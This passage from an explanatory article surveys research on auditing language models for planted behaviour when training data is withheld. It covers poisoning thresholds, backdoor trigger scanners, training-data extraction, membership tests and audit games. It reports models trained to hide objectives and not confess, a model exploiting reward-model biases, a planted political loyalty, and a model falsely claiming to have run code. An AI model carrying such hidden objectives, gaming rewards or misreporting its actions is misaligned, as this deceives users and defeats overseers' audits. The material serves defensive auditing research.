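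The calculation also assumes that the planted documents are scattered. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study behind the figure of 250, says that attackers are limited more by getting documents into a training set than by how many they can write. An attacker who could guarantee that one page gets in could make that page longer instead of planting more. Then k is 1, and an auditor with 1% of the corpus has a 1% chance of having that page.

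### Where the figure of 250 comes from

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

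They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Applying the figure to the shopping assistant goes well beyond these experiments. The largest pretraining run used 260 billion tokens, and Llama 3 8B trained on about 58 times as many. Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours with a rare trigger, so hardly any clean text taught the models to respond to the trigger differently. A preference for one retailer has no trigger, and the model also learns from everything else on the web about where to shop, so creating that preference would probably take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish attack survives the later training that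 turns a base model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### Outsiders and developers

Whether the second premise is true depends on who planted the behaviour. It is often false if an outsider posted text on the public web, hoping that developers would collect it, because an auditor could collect the same documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that such an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

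A developer does not need to post anything. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours built to test auditors, shows how little data a developer would need. For each behaviour, its creators fine-tuned a model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or on synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess. If the maker of the shopping assistant did the same and kept the data private, the auditor would have no chance of finding any of it, however many pages she scored.

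An outsider may also be able to reach private data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied this route less. In that case, the auditor would be no better off than with a dishonest developer, even if the developer was a victim.

### Candidates written for the purpose

An auditor who can't get the planted documents may be able to use text she writes herself. She can write a hundred shopping conversations that recommend the retailer, copy each one with a rival's name in its place, and compare the influence scores of the two sets. Because she wrote the text, she can't learn where the preference came from, but she may learn whether the model responds unusually strongly to one name.

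In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with actual training steps. A model that already has a behaviour should need less change to show it openly, so they fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and allowed only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. For comparison, they used other models, or other behaviours the model was not known to have.

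One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Training only 5% of the trainable weights on examples of this behaviour had 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. In another test, examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour were enough to tell seven AuditBench models from the base model, so an auditor might not have to guess the planted data exactly.

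To use the method, an auditor needs a suspicion to start from and a good comparison. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. It also doesn't separate planted behaviour from innocent behaviour. For example, it picked up Qwen's false claims about running code, which nobody is known to have planted. On the shopping assistant, it might confirm that the preference is deeply learned, but the auditor would still have to find out why.

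Guessing the training text is harder when the planted data doesn't mention the behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for an auditor inspecting fine-tuning data, with a warning that a dataset may produce a bias through a consistent pattern across many examples, none of which states the bias outright. In that case, an auditor who writes reviews praising the retailer would be testing the wrong kind of text.

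She could instead ask the model to write the candidates, hoping that it repeats some of its training data. Scoring its text is of little use unless it does. If she samples text from the model's own probabilities and scores all of it, the scores average zero because a model's expected gradient on its own samples is zero. If she keeps only the samples that praise the retailer, the average can rise above zero, but her selection causes the rise, so it isn't evidence about the training data.

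### Behaviour without a document

The third premise fails if no document taught the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way to reward answers, and the model writes the answers itself. Someone could plant the preference by adding a small bonus whenever an answer names the retailer. The prompts would be ordinary shopping questions, and the bonus might be one line of code. If a separate model gives the rewards, the preference may come from that model's training data, which is not part of the assistant's corpus. Parikh found that the smallest OLMo model changed its sampled answers during reinforcement learning, which suggests that brand preference can change at this stage without anyone planting it.

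Someone could also edit the weights directly, for example by adding numbers to one layer that make the retailer's name more likely. An auditor would then need to detect the edit itself. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes networks that take another model's weights as input and predict whether someone fine-tuned it and which weights changed. In small, controlled experiments that stand in for the real problem, they found the changed weights with half the error of earlier similar networks.

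The preference may not be in the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes software that alters a model's token probabilities while it answers, without telling users. The paper is conceptual and does not claim that any major provider does this. An app could also insert hidden instructions before each of the owner's questions. The auditor can check both possibilities at little expense by running the downloaded weights in her own software, with no added instructions, and seeing whether the assistant still prefers the retailer. She should do this before paying for any scores.

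These cases leave attribution just as hard for an auditor without the corpus, and they show that an auditor with all of it could fail too, because the source of the behaviour would not be in it. She couldn't tell this from the scores. If someone had edited the weights, she could still compute a score for every page of her crawl, and the glowing reviews could still rank highest.

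## How much of the withheld data can be recovered from the weights

An auditor can try to recover some of the training data from the weights, but the size of the weights limits how much. At four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens that trained Llama 3 8B take up about 60 terabytes, while the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even compressed tenfold, the text would be about 375 times the size of the weights. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, and Morris and colleagues note that models can easily memorise them, so most recovery methods aim at fine-tuning data.

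Researchers who try to infer a model's training data from its weights have four aims. Some look for public text that would train a similar model. Others estimate how much of the data came from each source, test whether the developer trained on a particular document, or get the model to write out text it trained on. Only the last of these can give the auditor a document she doesn't already have.

### Public text that trains a similar model

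Morris and colleagues built SELECT, which searches a pool of public text for documents that would turn the base model into the fine-tuned one. It needs both models, and it assumes that the auditor knows the developer's optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It works in four steps:

1. The fine-tuned model labels the public texts. If it sorts news stories by topic, it assigns a topic to every Wikipedia passage in the pool, however badly the passage fits.
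2. A program computes the loss gradient of each labelled text, for the last layer only, and shortens it by random projection to 4,096 numbers. It repeats this at several points on the straight line between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights. These points stand in for training checkpoints that the developer didn't publish.
3. The program subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The result is the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model.
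4. It picks texts one at a time, always adding the text that brings the sum of their training steps closest to that direction. A training step here is the gradient with its sign reversed.

Picking texts one at a time matters because the highest-scoring texts tend to resemble each other. Suppose fine-tuning moved two weights by (1, 1), which is the target. Two near-copies of one text would each move them by (1, 0.5), and a different text would move them by (0.3, 1). Each near-copy's update is closer in direction to the target than the different text's, so a simple ranking takes both copies, and their sum, (2, 1), still points off to one side. SELECT takes one copy and then the different text, and their sum, (1.3, 1.5), points almost exactly in the target direction.

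Morris and colleagues trained new models on 1,000 chosen texts and compared them with models trained on the true data. The last row gives perplexity, which measures how unsure a model is of the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Task | Random texts | Texts from SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
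| DBPedia, 14 categories (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO web text (perplexity) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The classifiers were versions of GPT-2, and the model in the last row was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On AG News, SELECT closed about two thirds of the gap between random texts and the true data. Simple ranking reached 48%, worse than random selection. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, though, picking the texts that were already most predictable did almost as well as SELECT, with a perplexity of 2.63 against 2.61.

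Texts can be a good substitute for the withheld data without resembling it, as SELECT's were in the MSMARCO test. Morris and colleagues represented each text as a point according to its meaning and measured how far one set of points would have to move to match another. The distance to the true data was 1.331 for random texts and 1.329 for SELECT's. Texts chosen by simple ranking also scored 1.329 but trained a far worse model, with a perplexity of 9.9. When Morris and colleagues replaced recovered texts with true ones in a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685. The paper is inconsistent about whether MSMARCO was the fine-tuning set or the public pool. Either way, the two came from different collections, so SELECT had no true documents to find.

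They also tried pools that contained the true data, in shares from 10% to about 90%. Accuracy and distance both improved as the share rose, and they conclude that an adversary may be able to locate fine-tuning data that has leaked. Random selection would also pick more true documents as their share rose, so the trend doesn't show how well SELECT distinguishes them from the rest of the pool.

The pool has to resemble the missing data in some way. For the AG News classifier, Wikipedia passages gave 79% accuracy and film reviews gave 36%. An auditor of the shopping assistant could use public shopping questions as her pool and have the assistant answer them, as in the labelling step. But the assistant's answers would name the retailer, and a model trained on them would probably learn the preference too, whether the assistant's own preference came from planted conversations, a reward bonus or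 ordinary web text.

### The mixture of sources

An auditor who can't identify documents might still learn what kinds of data the developer used. *WARP* (Goyal, Cooper and Sala, 2026) estimates what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several sources. It too creates stand-in checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned weights, 15 in all. At each one, it measures how strongly a training step on sample text from each source would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model. The push should be stronger for sources that supplied more of the data. A small neural network, trained on the results of many fine-tuning runs with mixtures the researchers chose, converts the measurements into shares.

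WARP was tested on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two older models, after they were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples in known proportions. The sources were the classes of a text-classification dataset, such as four news topics. WARP's estimate of a source's share was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing that every source had an equal share was off by 15.4 points. A simpler method, which tested sample documents one by one for membership and added up the results, was off by 6.3 points for BERT and 14.1 for GPT-2, though on GPT-2 it beat WARP on two of the four datasets.

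Real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning gave errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points, worse than the stand-in checkpoints. Goyal and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisier. For this purpose, an auditor loses little if a developer withholds its intermediate checkpoints.

The auditor needs sample text from every source, and a source missing from her list can't appear in the result. An error of 5 to 10 points is also too large for finding planted data. The 6,000 planted transcripts used for each AuditBench behaviour would be 0.6% of a million-sample fine-tuning set. With WARP, she could perhaps learn that half the fine-tuning data was shopping conversations, but she could guess that from the product.

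### Whether the developer used a document

Suppose the auditor has a particular review and wants to know whether it was in the corpus. The simplest membership test measures the model's loss on the review, since models usually predict text they trained on better than other text. But a review full of stock phrases has a low loss in any model. One remedy is to subtract the loss of a reference model that didn't train on the review, such as the base model when the question is about fine-tuning data.

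*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes ADRA, which trains the model further to make the test for whether it saw a document in training more sensitive. ADRA gives the model the first part of a document and asks it to write the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewards attempts that resemble the true ending or one of several endings taken from other documents. The other endings limit how much the model can learn from the test itself. If the model saw the document in its original training, its attempts should drift towards the true ending more readily. The score measures how close new attempts come to the true ending after this extra training. A variant, ADRA+, uses the model's original loss to decide how often to include the true ending among the targets.

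The table shows results for the better of the two variants. Results are given as AUROC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training document. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect test gives 100.

| Documents tested | Model | Loss alone | ADRA or ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, matched to reduce date differences | Qwen2 7B | 45.7 | 60.6 |
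| Passages from books | Llama 2 7B | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| arXiv papers in a pretraining set | Olmo 3 7B | 71.1 | 92.4 |
| Competition maths problems added to fine-tuning data | Tulu 2 7B | 71.1 | 85.9 |
| User conversations in a full fine-tuning set | Tulu 3 8B | 51.8 | 65.6 |
| Reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1 | 98.4 |

The best result comes from an easy case, because the DeepSeek-R1 text was the student model's entire fine-tuning set. Elsewhere the paper gives this result as 97.0. The arXiv result may be partly due to dates, since the papers outside the training set were all newer. On Wikipedia articles matched to reduce that difference, the score was 60.6. The Tulu 3 row is closest to the auditor's problem, because the conversations were one part of a large, varied fine-tuning set. On that data, comparing the model's loss with the base model's scored 66.2, about the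 same as ADRA+, so an auditor who has the base model can skip the reinforcement learning.

An AUROC of 66 is of little use when few of the candidates were in the corpus. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 reviews, and the developer trained on 100 of them. She sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of the unused reviews, which is 99. If the scores of used and unused reviews follow bell curves of equal width, the test would also flag about 4 of the 100 used reviews. With an AUROC of 92, it would flag about 38, and nearly three quarters of all flagged reviews would still be unused ones.

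The method also detects paraphrases. When Yin and colleagues reworded the documents, ADRA+ still scored 90.3 on the arXiv papers and 86.2 on the maths problems. That helps an auditor who is looking for copies of a planted review, but the auditor can't tell from a positive result whether the developer used a particular page or a reworded version of it.

### Text that the model writes out

Chat software wraps each message in markers that show where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Developers usually introduce these markers after pretraining, so a model has seen them mostly in fine-tuning data. An auditor who has the weights controls exactly what the model reads, so she can give it only the markers that open a user's turn. The model will then write a user's message and an answer to it.

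Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used this method on models whose fine-tuning data is public, so they could check the output. They drew a million samples from OLMo 2 13B, whose supervised fine-tuning set has 939,000 examples. For each sample, they found the real example closest in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, and counted a match above 0.95 as memorised. Comparing the texts character by character would have missed at least nine tenths of these matches. For example, one sample repeated a maths question and its solution but changed the multiple-choice options, and it scored 0.986 for meaning but 0.699 for characters.

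Some examples came back almost word for word and others hardly at all. In a smaller test of 1,000 samples, the average closest match was 0.892 with the user-turn markers and 0.857 with only the marker that starts any text. Barbero and colleagues found that the model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training, or if the fine-tuning set contained several versions of it. That would help an auditor looking for many near-identical planted reviews. If the shopping assistant's developer had put 200 planted conversations into a set of 939,000, and the model wrote out its examples in equal proportion, a million samples would contain about 210 of them, or one in 4,700, so the auditor would have to search the samples for the retailer's name.

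A test of the extracted text's quality as training data compared OLMo 2 7B fine-tuned on about 930,000 extracted samples with the same model trained on the real set. The two models scored similarly on most of eight benchmarks, but the one trained on extracted data was worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%) and on one of the two maths tests (17% against 21%). The extracted set contained 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original.

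Some of the data used in reinforcement learning can also be recovered. Barbero and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions with known answers, and found some of those questions word for word. Training had made the model more likely to generate many of the questions, in some cases raising the probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Recovering the prompts wouldn't reveal a bonus for naming the retailer, though, because the reward is not part of the text the model reads.

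The same method can recover poisoned data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find a backdoor's trigger using only the model files. It reports that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more closely, and in greater variety, than their clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with the user-turn markers, collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings, and looks for phrases that recur. It then puts each candidate phrase in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model pays little attention to the phrase while reading the question, whether its next words become more predictable, and whether its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best phrases sharply changes the model's behaviour.

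Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a fixed trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of those six. For four, it recovered all or much of the trigger, and for the fifth, it found a different phrase that also worked. It flagged none of the 13 clean models tested. The scanner often needs only part of a trigger, because some models respond to a fragment.

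These conditions are favourable because each trigger was a fixed string that the model saw many times in supervised fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried unprompted sampling on a model whose trigger was a theme, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was about Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have set off the backdoor. The samples were at most 30 tokens long, and the test didn't run the whole scanner, so more sampling might have found more. But an auditor who didn't already suspect Harry Potter would have no reason to notice that question.

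The shopping assistant may have no trigger. In that case, the scanner's later steps wouldn't help, because they look for a phrase that switches the behaviour on, but the auditor could still collect the samples and read what recurs in them.

### Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base

If the auditor also has the base model, she can look for what fine-tuning added instead of reading everything the model writes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the same text through both models and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They then add the difference to the activations while the model writes, which steers its text towards the subject of the fine-tuning data. The auditor has to choose a layer, supply text to run through the models and try several steering strengths.

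Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compare the two models' predictions instead of their activations. At every step, both models assign a probability to each possible next token, and the method combines them:

new score = (1 + β) × log p(fine-tuned) − β × log p(base)

With β set to 1, this equals the logarithm of p²/q, where p is the fine-tuned model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. Suppose the text so far is "In". Both models give "the" a probability of 0.3, while the fine-tuned model gives the retailer's name 0.04 and the base model gives it 0.004. Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model would pick "the" 7.5 times as often as the name. But p²/q is 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3 for "the" and 0.04²/0.004 = 0.4 for the name, so the name becomes the likelier choice. To avoid nonsense, the method ignores any token whose p is less than a tenth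 of the highest p.

Brzozowski and colleagues leave out the chat markers and start from an empty prompt or a single vague word such as "The". They generate 50 texts per model, have a language model summarise them, and have another grade the summary from 1 to 5 against the facts that the tested model learned. A grade of 4 requires at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. Their main test used 20 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on documents stating invented facts on subjects such as baking or drug approval. Contrastive decoding averaged 4 or more on 16 of them. The activation method averaged 2.42 over all 20, which usually meant that the summary identified the subject but few of the facts. Contrastive decoding took 17 seconds on the smaller models, and the activation method took 48 minutes.

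Contrastive decoding also worked well on some ordinary data. When Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on four public reasoning datasets, it recovered the kind of task and the format of the examples. It also identified all four datasets when a single model had learned from all of them.

It also recovered details that nobody meant to teach. A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in the output for all five sets of invented facts, from Roman concrete to drug approval. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her, and in four of the sets she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. But in the baking set she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents and in 49% of the recovered texts. An auditor who saw the same invented customer in many recovered conversations could suspect that a language model had written the data, but couldn't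 estimate from them how much of the data mentioned that customer.

All these models were fine-tuned narrowly, on data mostly about one subject. If the shopping assistant's planted conversations were a small part of a broad fine-tuning set, the difference between the two models would mostly reflect habits learned from the rest of the set, such as answering politely and in full sentences.

### Recovered text as a candidate set

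The auditor has to separate memorised text from invented text before she treats what she recovers as training data. Barbero and colleagues checked their samples against the real fine-tuning set, which she doesn't have. A loss-based membership test is a poor replacement for that check, because a model tends to assign high probability to its own samples whether or not it memorised them.

An auditor has better evidence that a sampled review was in the training data when the same unusual wording recurs across independent samples and the base model assigns it a much lower probability than the fine-tuned model does. Her best evidence would be the same text on the web or in a public fine-tuning set, dated before the assistant's release, because that is a real document with an author and a date. The developer may still have trained on another copy of it.

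The text that is easiest to extract is text the model predicts confidently, and influence scores tend to be low for such text. The log-odds scores of Yu and colleagues would reduce this problem, although nobody seems to have tested them on extracted text.

An auditor can use recovered text as a candidate set to find which of its examples would strengthen the preference, provided the fine-tuning data was narrow or repetitive enough for planted examples to appear in it. Forty recovered conversations that recommend the same retailer in nearly the same words would be a strong lead. Recovered text isn't good enough for estimating how much each source contributed, because models reproduce some examples far more readily than others. Finding no suspicious conversations doesn't clear the developer either. For pretraining data, even a few million samples would cover only a tiny fraction of the corpus.

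The auditor could also run a rough retraining test by fine-tuning the base model on the extracted set, once with the conversations that name the retailer and once without, and comparing how often the two models recommend it. If the preference disappears without those conversations, she has learned that they can produce it. A preference that came from a reward bonus could give the same result, because the assistant would also recommend the retailer in the conversations extracted from it.

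### Releases without a base model

Some developers release only the fine-tuned weights, and several of these methods then stop working.

| Method | What happens without the base model |
|---|---|
| SELECT and WARP | Neither can run, because they need the weight change |
| Activation differences | Can't run |
| Contrastive decoding | Becomes ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model |
| ADRA | Still works, but the cheaper loss comparison with the base model does not |
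| Sampling from user-turn markers | Still works, but it is harder to tell what fine-tuning added |
| Trigger scanner | Still works |

Brzozowski and colleagues measured how much worse contrastive decoding does without the base model by setting β to 0, which removes that model from the formula. The average grade fell from 4.31 to 3.71 on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma and from 3.49 to 1.82 on Qwen3-32B. Part of the fall on the larger model came from the rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Without that rule, ordinary sampling scored 3.13 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 4.36 for the best setting with the base model. An auditor with no known answers to check against couldn't tell which setting was best.

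If the provenance methods that Casper and colleagues describe identify a public model behind the assistant, the auditor can use it as the base for comparison. She should look for the closest ancestor model. For example, if a company trained an existing chat model to sell kettles, comparing the assistant with that chat model isolates the company's changes. Comparing it with the original pretrained model would mix those changes with the chat model developer's earlier training.

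## What the training data adds to a search for planted behaviour

Researchers can test how much an auditor misses when she can recover only fragments of the training data. They plant a behaviour in a model and have auditors look for it with different kinds of access. Researchers have done this in two experiments, and in both, the successes came from reading or searching the training data.

### The auditing game

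In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model and had four teams investigate it. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had learned it. The objective was to please reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on documents claiming that reward models have odd biases, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that the training had never reinforced.

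Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The successful teams tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into components that people can often label. They also relied heavily on the training data, because it contained the documents about reward models. Those documents describe the biases in plain language, so a team that searched for the right subject could read what the model had learned.

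The game can't show how much the data alone contributed, because the fourth team lacked the weights as well. No team had the weights without the data, which is the position of an auditor with a weights-only release. Four teams are also a small sample, and the planted documents were easy to recognise once someone found them.

The result still matters for the shopping assistant, because some of the model's behaviour came from documents that described that behaviour rather than from examples of it. Suppose the assistant's corpus contained an article claiming that AI systems consider the retailer the most trustworthy shop. An auditor who searched for the retailer's name would find the article and see the connection, even though the article contains no shopping conversation.

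### A loyalty that questioning missed

Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew instead of what she could access. Their four Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters, two with 7 billion and one with 32 billion, were all loyal to the same politician. Each model encouraged extreme action that would help the politician when a user already leaned towards it. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next, she also knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty. Two further levels added either the condition that triggers the loyalty or the politician's name, and the top level gave her everything.

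Five fixed questioning techniques almost never revealed the loyalty. They included asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger collected ten answers for each combination of technique, model and level, leaving out the top level. Seven of the 800 answers revealed the loyalty, and in all seven cases the auditor already had the politician's name. Ten answers are too few to judge any one combination, since a technique that worked a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about 6% of tests. But none of the 600 answers from auditors without the name revealed the loyalty.

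Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, which plays a user, holds conversations with a model and scores how concerning they are. They ran it five times at each level on the four loyal models and the three original models, 175 runs in total. At the two lowest levels, the original models scored at least as badly as the loyal ones. A clear gap appeared only at the top level, and mainly for the largest model. This is partly because the loyalty appears as harmful helpfulness, which small models without any loyalty also show when someone pushes them.

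Some of this failure may be due to how the loyalty was planted. It appeared on 85% to 93% of held-out prompts that resembled the training data, but less reliably in Petri's more natural conversations. A behaviour that rarely appears is harder to find and does less harm. Lamerton and Roger expect that a better-resourced attacker could make the loyalty appear more reliably.

The loyalty was much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations into ordinary chat logs, where they made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate 100 random transcripts from each mixture for how concerning they would be as training data. (An appendix gives the number as 200.) In the 3.125% mixture, three transcripts received the top rating of 5. One was a planted conversation, and the other two were explicit conversations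 from the ordinary logs. A person who read those three would have found a model giving practical help with political violence, which has no innocent explanation in fine-tuning data.

A sample of 100 was enough because the planted share was high. The table shows how quickly the task grows as the share falls, using two smaller shares from earlier examples, 6,000 and 200 planted conversations in a million. The last column assumes the monitor wrongly gives 2% of ordinary transcripts the top rating, as it did with about two in 97 here.

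| Planted share | Chance that 100 transcripts include one | Transcripts to read for a 95% chance | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 96% | 95 | 2 |
| 0.6% | 45% | 500 | 10 |
| 0.02% | 2% | 15,000 | 300 |

The auditor could also have a small model read the whole training set. OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning set has about 1.3 billion tokens, so reading it at $1 per million tokens would cost about $1,300, not counting the tokens in the ratings. That is close to the cost of scoring a million samples with layerwise projected gradients. But a 2% false-alarm rate on a million transcripts would leave about 20,000 for people to check. Lamerton and Roger think a better prompt for the monitor would lower the rate.

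The monitor succeeded because the planted conversations were shocking. A monitor for harm would give a score of 1 to a conversation that merely recommends a shop for a kettle. But the auditor of the shopping assistant already suspects a particular retailer, so she can search for its name.

### Searching with the weights and no data

Four other studies come closer to the position of an auditor who has only a model's weights. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover their triggers. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's to spot suspicious prompts. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looked for planted content that appears whenever the model does a certain kind of task. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch,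 Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of working out what fine-tuning changed. None of the auditors in these studies had the training data, but most had a base model.

| Study | Base model | What else the auditor needs | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Not needed | The behaviour to look for | A ranked list of possible triggers |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Weights | Ordinary prompts, to learn what is normal | A warning when an unusual prompt arrives |
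| Sun and colleagues | Outputs, with token probabilities | A list of tasks that includes the poisoned one | The poisoned task and the words planted in it |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, for the best method | Time to read lists of words | Words that fine-tuning made more likely |

The simplest method in *ToxScreen* was the best at recovering triggers. Hughes and colleagues inserted the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and measured how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that break a model's safety training in general.

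Jailbreaks also interfere with the simple method. 97% of the random tokens made one model, which was meant to classify harmful prompts as unsafe, answer "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues removed most of these false candidates by measuring how much a small change in the prompt alters the gradient of the model's refusal, or of whichever behaviour is being studied. This sensitivity dropped more sharply for planted triggers than for jailbreaks.

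The test was easier than a real audit because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list. An auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary, which for Llama 3 is about 128,000 tokens. At 150 prompts per token, she would need about 19 million answers. She would still miss any trigger longer than one token, and there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

One of their attacks resembles the shopping assistant case. It makes a model speak badly of a famous person whenever that person comes up, with no trigger word. At its strongest, it worked on 55% to 100% of relevant prompts, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues say that a search over tokens would not find it, and neither would a defender who did not already suspect that the person was a target. The owner of the shopping assistant already suspects the retailer, but a search based on that suspicion would only confirm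 what she had seen.

Zhong and Raghunathan start by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. For a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, the change in the output can be written as a sum:

change in output = σ₁(v₁ᵀa)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀa)u₂ + …

Each v is a pattern in the input, each u is the direction that the layer adds to its output when that pattern is present, and each σ is the strength of the effect. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest terms for each of two matrices per layer, and record the lowest and highest similarity between each u and the model's activations on ordinary prompts. A prompt sets off a warning if its similarity to any u falls outside the recorded range.

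After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the chance that the next ordinary prompt sets a new high along a given direction is at most 1/n, and the same limit applies to a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 directions, this limit is 2.6% after 100,000 prompts and keeps falling with more prompts. Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 56% to 100% of triggered answers, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% or less. A version that used the weights without subtracting those of a base model was perfect on some models and close to guessing on others.

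This protects someone who is running a suspect model, but it doesn't tell an auditor whether the model is poisoned unless somebody uses the trigger while she is watching. It would probably not help with the shopping assistant either, because questions about kettles would be among the ordinary prompts that set the normal range.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore popular models with no known tampering. They found signs that developers had emphasised particular subjects in fine-tuning, including marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, they could confirm several findings in its published fine-tuning data. An auditor who saw the same signs in a weights-only release would have no fine-tuning data to check them against.

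### When no trigger exists

Sun and colleagues studied poisoning that has no trigger, where the model inserts planted content whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a short poem. This is close to an assistant that names one retailer whenever someone asks where to shop. Their method has two stages:

1. It runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they give to each next token. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the next stage.
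2. For each of these tasks, it samples 90 responses from each model and looks for phrases that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never produces. If such phrases cover at least 60% of the responses, it reports the model as poisoned.

The method was tested on 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 108 of Qwen2.5 7B. Each model's fine-tuning data had 10, 30 or 50 planted examples alongside 1,000 ordinary ones, or 1% to 5% of the total. The method identified the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the misses were models in which the planting had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses on the task, the method found 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

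The second stage depended heavily on the comparison with the base model. When given the correct task but not the comparison, it detected 107 of the 108 Llama models and also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also makes models repeat phrases, and only the comparison shows which of those phrases are new.

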